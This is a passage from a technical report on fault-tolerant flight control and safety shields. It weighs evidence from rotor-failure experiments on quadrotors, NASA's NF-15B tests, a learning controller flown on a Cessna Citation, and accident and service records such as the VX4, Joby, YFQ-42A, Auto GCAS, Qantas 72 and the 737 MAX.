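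The flight tests disabled a rotor on the real craft in three ways. In two flights, software stopped a motor while the quadrotor followed a figure of eight at 1 m/s, and the largest errors were 0.32 and 0.34 m. In another test, an experimenter struck a propeller of the hovering craft with a wooden stick, briefly jamming the motor. The software detected the failure within 27 milliseconds. The craft dropped from 1 m to 0.45 m above the ground, then climbed back while spinning. In further flights, the experimenters removed a propeller. One of these flights lasted 66.7 seconds indoors, with a person moving obstacles into the craft's way.

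These flights are a more realistic test than scaling a motor signal, but the paper does not report the total number of real flights or how many failed. Its success rates of 90 to 100% come from simulation.

### Detection delay and recovery time

An earlier study, *Experimental System Design of an Active Fault-Tolerant Quadrotor* (Yeom et al., 2024), separated the time needed to detect a failure from the time needed to recover. Software slowed one rotor of a 700 g quadrotor while it hovered in an indoor arena, where cameras tracked its position. The controller received no message about the fault, so it estimated the damage from the extra effort needed to hold the quadrotor steady. If the estimate exceeded 50%, the controller stopped controlling heading.

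| Injected damage | Height lost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 m |
| 60% | 0.08 m |
| 70% | 0.13 m |
| 80% | 0.6 m |

Up to 70%, the controller could largely compensate for the weak rotor by commanding more thrust from it. At 80%, where the jump occurs, the rotor only idled and produced almost no thrust, so adaptation was no longer enough. The software reacted within about 100 milliseconds, but the craft still fell for almost a second.

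A craft that has lost a quarter of its lift falls only about 1 cm in 100 milliseconds. Most of the quadrotor's drop came afterwards, while it was building up its spin. With two working rotors on opposite sides, it can tilt about only one body axis, so it has to turn until that axis lines up with the correction it needs. Yeom and colleagues found that their craft needed to spin at more than about 10 radians per second, or one turn every 0.6 s. At lower rates it swayed more and more and eventually crashed. Above 35 radians per second, its gyroscope could no longer measure the rotation. Spin-up time counts as much as detection time in the delay formula for shields that identify faults in flight.

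The stick experiment supports this explanation. Its detector was almost four times as fast, but the craft still lost 0.55 m. The comparison is rough, because the two quadrotors differed and the stick also pushed the craft.

Faster detection matters more when a craft is moving than when it is hovering. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues tested their flight controller with both their own detector and an older one. Every hovering craft recovered with either detector. The table gives the results for actuator failures during a figure of eight flown at 2 m/s.

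| Failure | Detector | Detection time | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost propeller | New | 0.184 s | 18 of 20 |
| Lost propeller | Earlier | 0.253 s | 12 of 20 |
| Stopped motor | New | 0.028 s | 20 of 20 |
| Stopped motor | Earlier | 0.225 s | 14 of 20 |

For the lost propeller, a difference of only 0.07 s coincided with six more crashes. With 20 flights in each group, chance could explain the extra crashes, but the flights with a stopped motor show the same pattern. A likely reason is that a manoeuvring craft is already tilted when the rotor fails and tips further before the controller reacts.

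Yeom and colleagues recommend flying at least 1 m above the ground. That margin suits a hovering craft like theirs, but a quadrotor descending at 2 m/s when a rotor fails would lose nearly 2 m more in the second before it recovers. Flying faster also reduces accuracy after recovery. With one failed rotor, the typical horizontal error grew from about 4 cm at 0.5 m/s to over 50 cm at 3 m/s, which is more than the forest planner's target clearance.

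### Trials that control only part of the motion

Some experiments leave out part of the flight to make the test safer or simpler. In *Fault-Tolerant Control of Quadrotors with Actuator Faults*, Satoh and Tabata (2026) lifted a 308 g quadrotor off the ground and controlled its height by hand while an adaptive controller kept it level. Software then weakened one rotor. The controller had no fault detector and received no warning, but it continuously estimated how much thrust and drag each rotor produced per unit of speed and adjusted its commands to match.

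The craft stayed level, although it swayed more than before. With a standard controller, the same fault made its angles diverge. The method also kept the craft level when a second rotor weakened at the same time. The paper shows one run for each case, which is too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

The severity of the fault is unclear. Satoh and Tabata describe it as a cut in rotor speed to 80%, but their equation cuts the thrust to 80%. A rotor at 80% of its speed would produce only 64% of its thrust. The difference matters because, by the paper's measurements, this quadrotor can lift only about 1.35 times its weight. The weak rotor could just carry a quarter of the craft's weight at 80% of its thrust, but not at 64%, so the craft could not hover level. The published results cover the craft's angles and rotor speeds but not its height, so they don't show which reduction was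 applied.

The motors reached their top speed after the fault, and Satoh and Tabata expect that this quadrotor could not handle a much worse fault. Their method assumes that a fault stays constant once it occurs. They describe the experiment as a step towards complete flight tests that also control height and position.

A fixed rig restricts the motion even more. DroneXL (2026) reports on a runtime assurance method from the University of Houston, tested in the laboratory on equipment that could move about only a couple of axes. Such a test can show that a filter runs on real motors and sensors and respects its limits, but not what happens when a craft that loses thrust also falls, drifts and turns, because the stand restrains those movements. It therefore can't measure the height lost during recovery, which was the main danger in the rotor experiments above.

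### A barrier filter outdoors

The quadrotors with failed rotors had no shield. In *"Provably Safe" in the Wild*, Ho, Shih and colleagues (2020) at Carnegie Mellon University tested a shield, but on a quadrotor with no deliberate fault. The quadrotor estimated its position from onboard cameras, and the shield, a barrier filter, failed to maintain safety in 4 of 16 outdoor trials.

With so few trials, the 25% failure rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 52%, so it is a poor prediction for another drone or site. The causes that Ho and colleagues name are more informative: sudden errors in the estimated state, disturbances that the filter did not account for, and a delay between commanding an acceleration and getting it.

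Each cause breaks an assumption of the barrier theorem, as a calculation can show. Their filter uses an exponential control barrier function, which suits vehicles whose commands set acceleration while safety depends on position. It requires

d²h/dt² + k₁·dh/dt + k₀·h ≥ 0

where h can be the distance to an obstacle and k₁ and k₀ are positive constants. Take k₁ = 2 and k₀ = 1, with distances in metres and times in seconds. A drone 2 m from an obstacle and approaching at 2 m/s then has to slow down at 2 m/s² or more.

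- If the drone's position estimate is wrong and puts the obstacle 3 m away, the filter asks for only 1 m/s².
- If a gust pushes the drone towards the obstacle at 0.5 m/s², a command of 2 m/s² slows it at only 1.5 m/s².
- If the drone takes 0.3 s to respond, it covers 0.6 m at its original speed and then needs 2.6 m/s² instead of 2.

A filter that measures its state continuously can correct some of these errors later, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will do so in time. The delayed response is especially relevant to actuator faults because it has the same effect as the slow actuator described at the start of this report, though it can occur even in a healthy drone. A worn motor that responds even later would make this existing problem worse.

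Sixteen flights are also too few to measure the added effect of a fault. Four of the original flights failed. If the researchers repeated the trials with a weakened rotor, at least 11 of the 16 new flights would have to fail for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A fault that doubled the failure rate would probably not produce a significant difference.

Some of the same researchers later tried to bring perception into the design of the filter. ViSafe (Kapoor et al., 2025) is a camera-based collision avoidance system for high-speed flight whose barrier functions start from what the cameras detect. This addresses errors in the estimated state more directly than it addresses an actuator's weak or late response.

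### A frozen tail surface on an F-15

Large aircraft give pilots more time to react, but a failed test can kill the crew. In 2006, NASA tested an adaptive controller on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which software froze the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control.

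With one stabilator frozen, a pitch command produces only half the usual pitching moment and also makes the aircraft roll. In the measured response, the aircraft rolled more than it pitched. The experimenters froze the surface at its position for steady flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. The larger offsets jolted the aircraft at the start and left the other surfaces less room to move. Once the aircraft had settled, it responded to small commands in much the same way in all three cases.

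The controller had no information about the cause of the problem. It compared the aircraft's motion with a model of the desired response, and a neural network adjusted its weights while the error remained large. To keep the network from adjusting to small errors, engineers made it ignore errors up to 120% of those seen in simulated manoeuvres. They also limited the size of its weights. The network ran on a research computer without a backup, while the protected flight computers enforced limits and contained safety monitors. The arrangement resembles the Simplex design, with the neural network as the unverified part.

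Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, a task that demands small, precise corrections. They did this with the control surface working normally, with it frozen, and with it frozen and the adaptive network switched on. The network generally improved the pitch response but caused a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections are out of phase with the aircraft's motion and amplify it.

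In a NASA presentation on the flights, Bosworth points to an interaction between the pilot and the controller as both adapted. Both were correcting the same error, and each changed how the aircraft responded to the other. A test with an automatic pilot that never changes its technique would not have revealed this interaction. According to the presentation, the controller's weights moved in the right direction and turbulence did not harm the learning. The safety system disengaged the controller only after very aggressive pilot inputs.

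Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes another series of flights, which imitated a sudden loss of pitch stability. The network improved the aircraft's stability margins. However, the real aircraft was more stable than the aerodynamic model predicted, so the injected failure was milder than the engineers had planned, and they began changing the software to make it more severe. If they had relied on simulation alone, they would have credited the controller with handling a harder fault than the aircraft experienced.

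NASA's AirSTAR project avoided the risk to a crew by flying a remotely piloted scale version of the Generic Transport Model. At 5.5% of full size, a properly scaled model responds about 4.3 times as fast as the airliner, so a detection delay of 1 s on the airliner corresponds to about 0.23 s on the model. Researchers who use the same computer and sensors on both have to allow for this, because the controller will seem slower on the model than it would at full size.

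### A learning controller on a business jet

In November 2022 and August 2023, the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology flew a Cessna Citation II business jet with a controller that starts with no model of the aircraft. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws…* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes the trials. For the first 20 to 25 seconds of a trial, the software moves the control surfaces in a set pattern and learns how the aircraft responds. It then uses what it learned to follow commanded pitch or roll rates, one axis at a time.

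Five of the 21 trials did not meet the design requirements. In two of these, the software learned a model with the signs reversed, as if the elevator worked backwards. In two others, the aircraft drifted from level flight, once because the learning period was too short.

| Learning method | Trials | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn first, then fly with fixed settings | 10 | 5 |
| Keep learning while flying | 11 | 0 |

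The contrast is weaker evidence for continuous learning than it looks, because all the trials with that method came after the team had improved the test signals and the length of the learning phase. Eleven trials without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%, by the calculation for clean test records in the previous section.

No actuator failed in these flights. Instead, the crew changed the aircraft's behaviour by lowering the landing gear in one trial and extending the flaps by 15° and 40° in two others. The controller handled all three changes, with slight oscillation at 40° of flap. But Konatala and colleagues reset it after every trial, and each trial seems to have begun with the gear or flaps already in position. The results therefore show that the controller can learn to fly the aircraft in several configurations. They are much weaker evidence of how it would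 respond if a control surface stuck mid-flight, when it would start from a low-uncertainty model of a healthy aircraft.

The tests took place 2,000 to 3,650 m above the ground, in airspace agreed with the pilots beforehand. A controller that learns the elevator's effect backwards at that height fails the trial, whereas the same error during a landing approach would be an emergency.

### What a safety pilot hides

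The US Air Force's VENOM programme uses F-16 fighters to test software that flies the aircraft. A pilot could take control during its 2026 flights, which protects the crew and the aircraft. But the flight record can't show whether a takeover was necessary, the same problem as with the self-driving car's braking in the previous section. If the pilot takes over in four of a shield's 20 flights with a weak actuator and the other 16 go well, the shield's failure rate in the test could be from 0 to 20%.

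A shield designed to act late is harder to test because the safety pilot is more likely to act first. Auto GCAS, for example, waits until most pilots would already have pulled up. If the safety pilot pulls up when most pilots would, the test will never exercise the shield. An automatic monitor has the same effect if its limits are tighter than the shield's. If the monitor ends each trial at a height of 100 m and the shield would have acted at 60 m, even a hundred safe flights provide no evidence that the shield works.

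Researchers can give the shield an imaginary floor, for example 1,000 m above the real ground. Crossing it counts as a crash but harms nobody, so the pilot can wait longer before taking over. The thinner air at the higher altitude slightly changes how the aircraft responds, and any sensor that measures height above the terrain needs simulated data to detect the imaginary floor instead of the real ground.

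Safety rules also determine which faults researchers test. Crews will not test a failure if they doubt they can recover from it, or inject one just after take-off. The results therefore omit the most dangerous combinations of fault, speed and height, so a high success rate partly reflects the choice of tests. If the fault exists only in software, recovery is also easier than it would be in service, because the pilot can switch off the experiment and get back a healthy aircraft instead of having to land with, for example, a jammed stabilator.

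### Injected and natural faults

The method used to create a fault determines which of its effects the test includes.

| How researchers create the fault | Effects included | Effects left out |
|---|---|---|
| Software slows or stops a motor | Loss of thrust, spinning | Vibration, damage to other parts |
| A stick strikes the propeller | Impact, jammed motor | Lasting mechanical damage |
| A person removes the propeller | Motor turning without thrust | Vibration from a broken blade |
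| Software freezes a control surface | Weaker control, unwanted roll | Loose or broken surface, loss of hydraulic power |

Faults injected through software make experiments repeatable, because an experimenter can cut the same rotor's output by the same amount at the same moment and change only the controller. They can also be unrealistically easy to detect, because the motor may stop cleanly while its speed sensor keeps working. A real electrical fault might disable the motor and the sensor together, and the monitor would then have to determine whether the motor had failed or only the sensor.

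Injected faults also differ from natural ones in timing. Experimenters often inject a fault in hover or steady flight, at a height they have chosen, with nothing else going wrong. Zhou and colleagues note that motors typically fail because they overheat under heavy load or poor cooling, and propellers because of impacts or fatigue. Natural faults are therefore more likely when the craft is climbing hard, is carrying a heavy load or has just hit something. At those times it also has the least spare thrust or is already out of balance.

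Natural faults can be easier to handle when they give warning. An overheating motor may weaken for some time before it stops, and a cracked blade may vibrate before it breaks. A monitor that recognised these signs could land the craft while all its rotors still worked. Zhou and colleagues' software can miss very slight or brief faults, and they suggest adding measurements of vibration and temperature. Tests that use abrupt software faults can't show whether those measurements would help, because such faults give no warning.

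## Accident reports and service records

In August 2023, the British company Vertical Aerospace was flying a prototype of its VX4 electric air taxi by remote control to test how it hovered with one of its eight motors switched off. An unplanned actuator fault occurred during the test when a blade broke off the propeller of a different motor. The aircraft hit the ground about three seconds later. Nobody was aboard.

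### The VX4's second failure

*AAIB investigation to VA-1X, G-EVTL* (2024), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), traces the crash to the glue that bonded the outer sheath of each front propeller blade to its carbon-fibre spar. On motor 3, the bond failed while the propeller was turning at 1,200 revolutions per minute, and part of the blade came off. The unbalanced propeller then broke the pylon that held it. The broken section swung upwards and tore the wiring in the wing, cutting two of the six data lines between the flight computers and the motors and leaving a third with an intermittent connection.

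| Motor | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Front left, outer | Off for the test, then restarted automatically |
| 3 | Front right, inner | Lost a blade and shut down |
| 4 | Front right, outer | Slowed for a second, later received a command of zero |
| 7 | Rear right, inner | Lost contact with the computers, then lost thrust |
| 8 | Rear right, outer | Slowed for a second |
| 2, 5, 6 | Left side | No failure reported |

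Motor 1 restarted successfully. If the broken blade had disabled only motor 3, the aircraft would have been back to one missing motor, which it was designed to survive. But the damaged wiring led to the loss of two more. The computers could no longer determine which way motor 4 was tilted, so they commanded zero speed from it, as the design required. That rule makes sense for one lost signal, since thrust in an unknown direction is dangerous, but here it removed lift that the aircraft needed.

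The control software also overestimated motor 3's speed for about a second after the motor's own electronics had started shutting it down. To keep the aircraft balanced, the software slowed motors 4 and 8, which were on the side already losing lift. A safety filter without information about the fault makes the same kind of error when its calculations include thrust that is no longer available.

The aircraft stayed roughly level but hit the ground at 5.9 m/s, about twice the speed its landing gear could take. If thrust had stayed a fifth below the aircraft's weight, a fall from 9 m would have ended at that speed after about three seconds, which matches the actual duration. The landing would have been within the gear's limit only if the shortfall had averaged no more than about 5% of the weight. The AAIB gives no figures for the thrust still available, so it is unclear whether a better control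 law could have reduced the shortfall enough.

The bond failure and the damage that followed are well established, because investigators had the blade, the wreckage, video and flight data. The cause of the bond failure is partly inferred. The manufacturer calculated that 5% of the bonded area would have been enough to hold the sheath, so the AAIB considers it likely that manufacturing defects grew in service until less than that remained bonded. Scans of two spare blades found widespread voids in the glue. The recorded data contained no warning before the blade came off, so a vibration monitor like the one Zhou and colleagues suggest for drones would probably not have helped.

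The fault began in an actuator, spread to the data lines, and then triggered software rules that worked as designed. The test plan included switching off one motor cleanly. The AAIB does not list the failures the company had simulated, so it is unclear whether they included a lost blade. But the manufacturer's 36 improvements after the crash include changes to the control laws, the data network and the wiring routes, which suggests that the design had not allowed for this combination of events.

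### Joby's propeller blades

Joby Aviation, an American air taxi company, lost a prototype in California in February 2022, also during a remotely piloted test. The aircraft had six tilting propellers with five blades each. On each propeller, one actuator set the angle of all five blades, and another mechanism tilted the whole unit to switch between hovering and forward flight.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sets out the sequence in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*:

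1. The aircraft dived to 181 knots, deliberately beyond its expected operating conditions.
2. Propeller 3, on the inner right wing, reached a speed near one of its natural frequencies, and its vibration grew rapidly.
3. Some of its blades turned to a steeper angle than the actuator was commanding.
4. One blade broke near the root and hit the neighbouring propeller, which lost a blade and separated from the wing.
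5. The right tail propeller also lost a blade and separated, followed by others. The aircraft rolled left into an inverted dive and broke up.

The equation v = e·u + b describes this fault badly, because a single effectiveness and offset per propeller cannot represent five blades at different angles. The commanded angle was normal for cruise, so a monitor that checked only that angle would not have detected the fault. Video shows the failing blade at a steeper angle than the others only about 0.07 seconds before it came off. The quadrotor detector in the previous section needed 0.105 seconds to detect a lost propeller. The vibration started earlier, but the NTSB does not say how much earlier. Once the propellers began to separate, no commands could have restored control.

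The NTSB is confident that the blade separation started the break-up, and lists the tilt mechanism's linkage as a contributing factor. It is more cautious about the physics, saying that the high speed and the faulty tilt mechanism "likely" excited the vibration, which likely pushed the blades past their design limits. Much of this rests on Joby's frame-by-frame study of a damaged video file that the NTSB recovered from a cockpit camera. The recorder for vibration and strain data did not survive the crash.

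Joby had predicted the natural frequency, and earlier flights had excited it during transitions between hover and forward flight. Its analysis had not predicted such strong vibration in cruise. That vibration came from airflow effects that matter only above the aircraft's maximum design speed.

Data from earlier flights contained signs of the mechanical problem. Propeller 3's tilt actuators had been more active in cruise than those of its counterpart on the left wing, its linkage had carried higher loads, and its resonance had been stronger. Joby found this pattern in the data after the crash, but a monitor that compared the two sides might have found it sooner. A shield that enforced the normal speed limit would have prevented the dive, but test crews have to exceed normal limits to learn how the aircraft behaves there.

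### A new autopilot on the YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A uncrewed jet crashed shortly after take-off from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, in which drones fly alongside crewed fighters.

General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash, in one sentence, to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". It does not specify whether the software had the wrong figures or misused the right ones. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design developed for this aircraft. The autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot" software that chooses manoeuvres, according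 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, so the accident is not evidence against that software.

The fault therefore lay in software, and nothing published points to a failed actuator. But when an aircraft is heavier than its autopilot assumes, it responds to commands as if its actuators were weak. A shield that took its weight figure from the same autopilot would have the same error and could approve a command it should have rejected, so a shield's independence from the controller depends partly on where it gets its data.

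General Atomics' *GA-ASI Moves Into Ground Testing of New YFQ-42A CCA* (2025) dates the first ground tests to 7 May 2025. The first flight followed that August, so the type had been flying for more than seven months before the mishap. The company's statement about the cause does not give the total flight hours, the weights and balances covered in earlier tests, or whether a monitor or backup controller tried to intervene. In Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026), an Air Force official said "we pushed the envelope", which suggests a new flight condition but doesn't identify it.

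Flights resumed on 20 May with corrected software. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* that by 1 December the aircraft had fired a missile from its internal bay at a digital target.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in service

The F-16's Auto GCAS has the best publicly available service record of any shield on an aircraft. It uses navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. If so, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

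Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both pages are undated, and parts of Lockheed Martin's text describe 2019 as the future, so the current total may be higher. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's combat aviation headquarters, reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure in 103 test flights during development.

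Such evidence has also accumulated slowly for Garmin Autoland, an emergency system that can land a light aircraft when the pilot is unable to. More than 2,500 aircraft carry it, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which was successful. The next table applies the earlier calculation for clean test records.

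| Record | Successes | Highest plausible failure rate, if there were no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Garmin Autoland in service | 1 | 95% |
| Auto GCAS in service | 12 | 22% |
| Auto GCAS in development tests | 1,670 | 0.2% |

The test record is much larger than the more realistic service record, but the crews expected the pull-ups, many of which were probably alike. The count of saves in service leaves out any crash that the system should have prevented. AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. Twelve saves are too few to confirm that figure, because a system that worked only 80% of the time would still have a 7% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

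Auto GCAS uses GPS and a stored terrain map, according to AFRL, so it cannot detect an obstacle missing from the map.

A more important limit is that Lockheed Martin describes the system's purpose as preventing crashes of undamaged aircraft. The record contains no known save with a failed actuator, and a late pull-up leaves little height for a weaker recovery. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45° and 250 m/s with its wings level. At constant speed, a 5 g pull-up uses about 450 m of height. If a damaged tail surface limited the aircraft to 3 g, it would need about 870 m. A system that starts its recovery 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a 5 g pull-up would work has about 265 m to spare, so the damaged aircraft would hit the ground. In this example, any pull-up below about 3.5 g would fail. The saves therefore show that a shield can work in service, but not that it can withstand an actuator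 fault.

### Qantas flight 72

A protection system can also cause an accident when every actuator is working. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched down twice without a command from the pilots. The movements injured at least 119 of the 315 people aboard.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011) found that one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending short bursts of false values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. These values triggered the flight control computers' stall protection, which commanded the nose down, and the elevators moved as commanded.

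The computers guarded against bad data by comparing the three angle readings, and they normally flew on the average of two of them. If one of those two suddenly deviated from the other readings, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. But they could accept another false value that arrived just as that period ended, so two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could defeat a check that handled single spikes and lasting failures well.

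This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340, so ordinary test flights would almost certainly not have revealed the weakness. The Bureau could not determine what triggered the fault in the air data unit. It knew of only three such failures in more than 128 million hours of operation. Airbus redesigned the algorithm after the accident.

A shield could compare such readings with other sensors. Some of the false angles were above 50°, and an aircraft that really pitched up that far in cruise would also register violent accelerations. But designers have to set these checks carefully when actuators can fail, because a control surface that runs away to its stop can move an aircraft in ways that a healthy one never does. A check that rejects every unusual reading might therefore reject a true one during the fault.

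### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS added its own command instead of checking the pilots' commands, but like many shields it acted when a measured value crossed a threshold. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so one bad sensor could trigger it wrongly.

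Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave a false high reading. Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air sensor read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it incorrectly. Ethiopian investigators blamed the Ethiopian sensor's failure on electrical defects from the aircraft's production, while the NTSB considered a bird strike more likely. In both crashes the stabilizer moved as commanded, and the faults were in a sensor and in software that acted on its false readings.

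MCAS also had too much authority. Boeing first planned to let it move the stabilizer by up to 0.6° at a time and later raised the limit to 2.5°. MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilots corrected the movement. The limit on each activation therefore did not limit the total movement, and two uncorrected activations could add up to 5°. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the crash.

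Boeing had tested a version of this failure in a simulator. According to a 2019 NTSB safety recommendation report, the tests included an unwanted MCAS movement but not the false sensor reading that could cause one. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a stall warning and several other alerts, which made it harder for the crews to recognise the problem. Many drone experiments likewise inject one effect of a fault without its cause.

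The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once per event, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. These changes suit a function that the aircraft can fly without. But if a shield is a drone's only protection against hitting the ground, switching it off after a sensor disagreement leaves the drone unprotected. A third sensor would let the shield outvote a faulty one, although flight 72 shows that the voting logic can fail too.

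Capping a shield's commands limits the harm from a false alarm but also rules out some recoveries. Auto GCAS needs a 5 g pull-up to save an unconscious pilot, and a shield compensating for a weak actuator may need larger commands than usual. A human override helps on a crewed aircraft, but a drone flying on its own has no one to use it.

### What accident and service records leave out

Accident investigators work backwards from a bad outcome, which makes some causes look more predictable than they were. Joby's data showed an asymmetry between two mirrored propellers before the crash. That asymmetry is a good warning if almost no healthy prototypes show a similar one, but useless if half of them do. One crash can't establish which is true, because investigators don't write accident reports about prototypes with uneven propellers that land safely.

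Counts of crashes and saves also mean little without the total number of flights or faults. The VX4 crashed on its 22nd programme flight. If every flight carried the same risk, this is consistent with a crash rate between about 0.1% and 16% per flight. The published statements on the YFQ-42A don't give enough information for even this rough estimate. Auto GCAS's numbers leave out how often it pulled up unnecessarily and how often it failed when the danger was real.

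Even a recorded save leaves some doubt about what would have happened without the system. The student pilot over Arizona woke during the automatic recovery and pulled harder, so both the pilot and the shield contributed to the last part of it. The evidence that the shield prevented a crash is still strong because the aircraft was falling so fast when the recovery began, but saves from slower descents could be harder to judge.

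Near misses are the largest gap in accident records of actuator faults. An aircraft may land safely without anyone noticing that its controller doubled the commanded aileron deflection to compensate for a weak actuator, or that its shield stopped a descent with a metre to spare. The first case would be good evidence of fault tolerance and the second would be a warning, but neither appears in an accident database. Operators could find both by searching routine flight data for actuators that respond less than they should, although a fault too small for the monitor to detect in flight may be just as hard to find afterwards.
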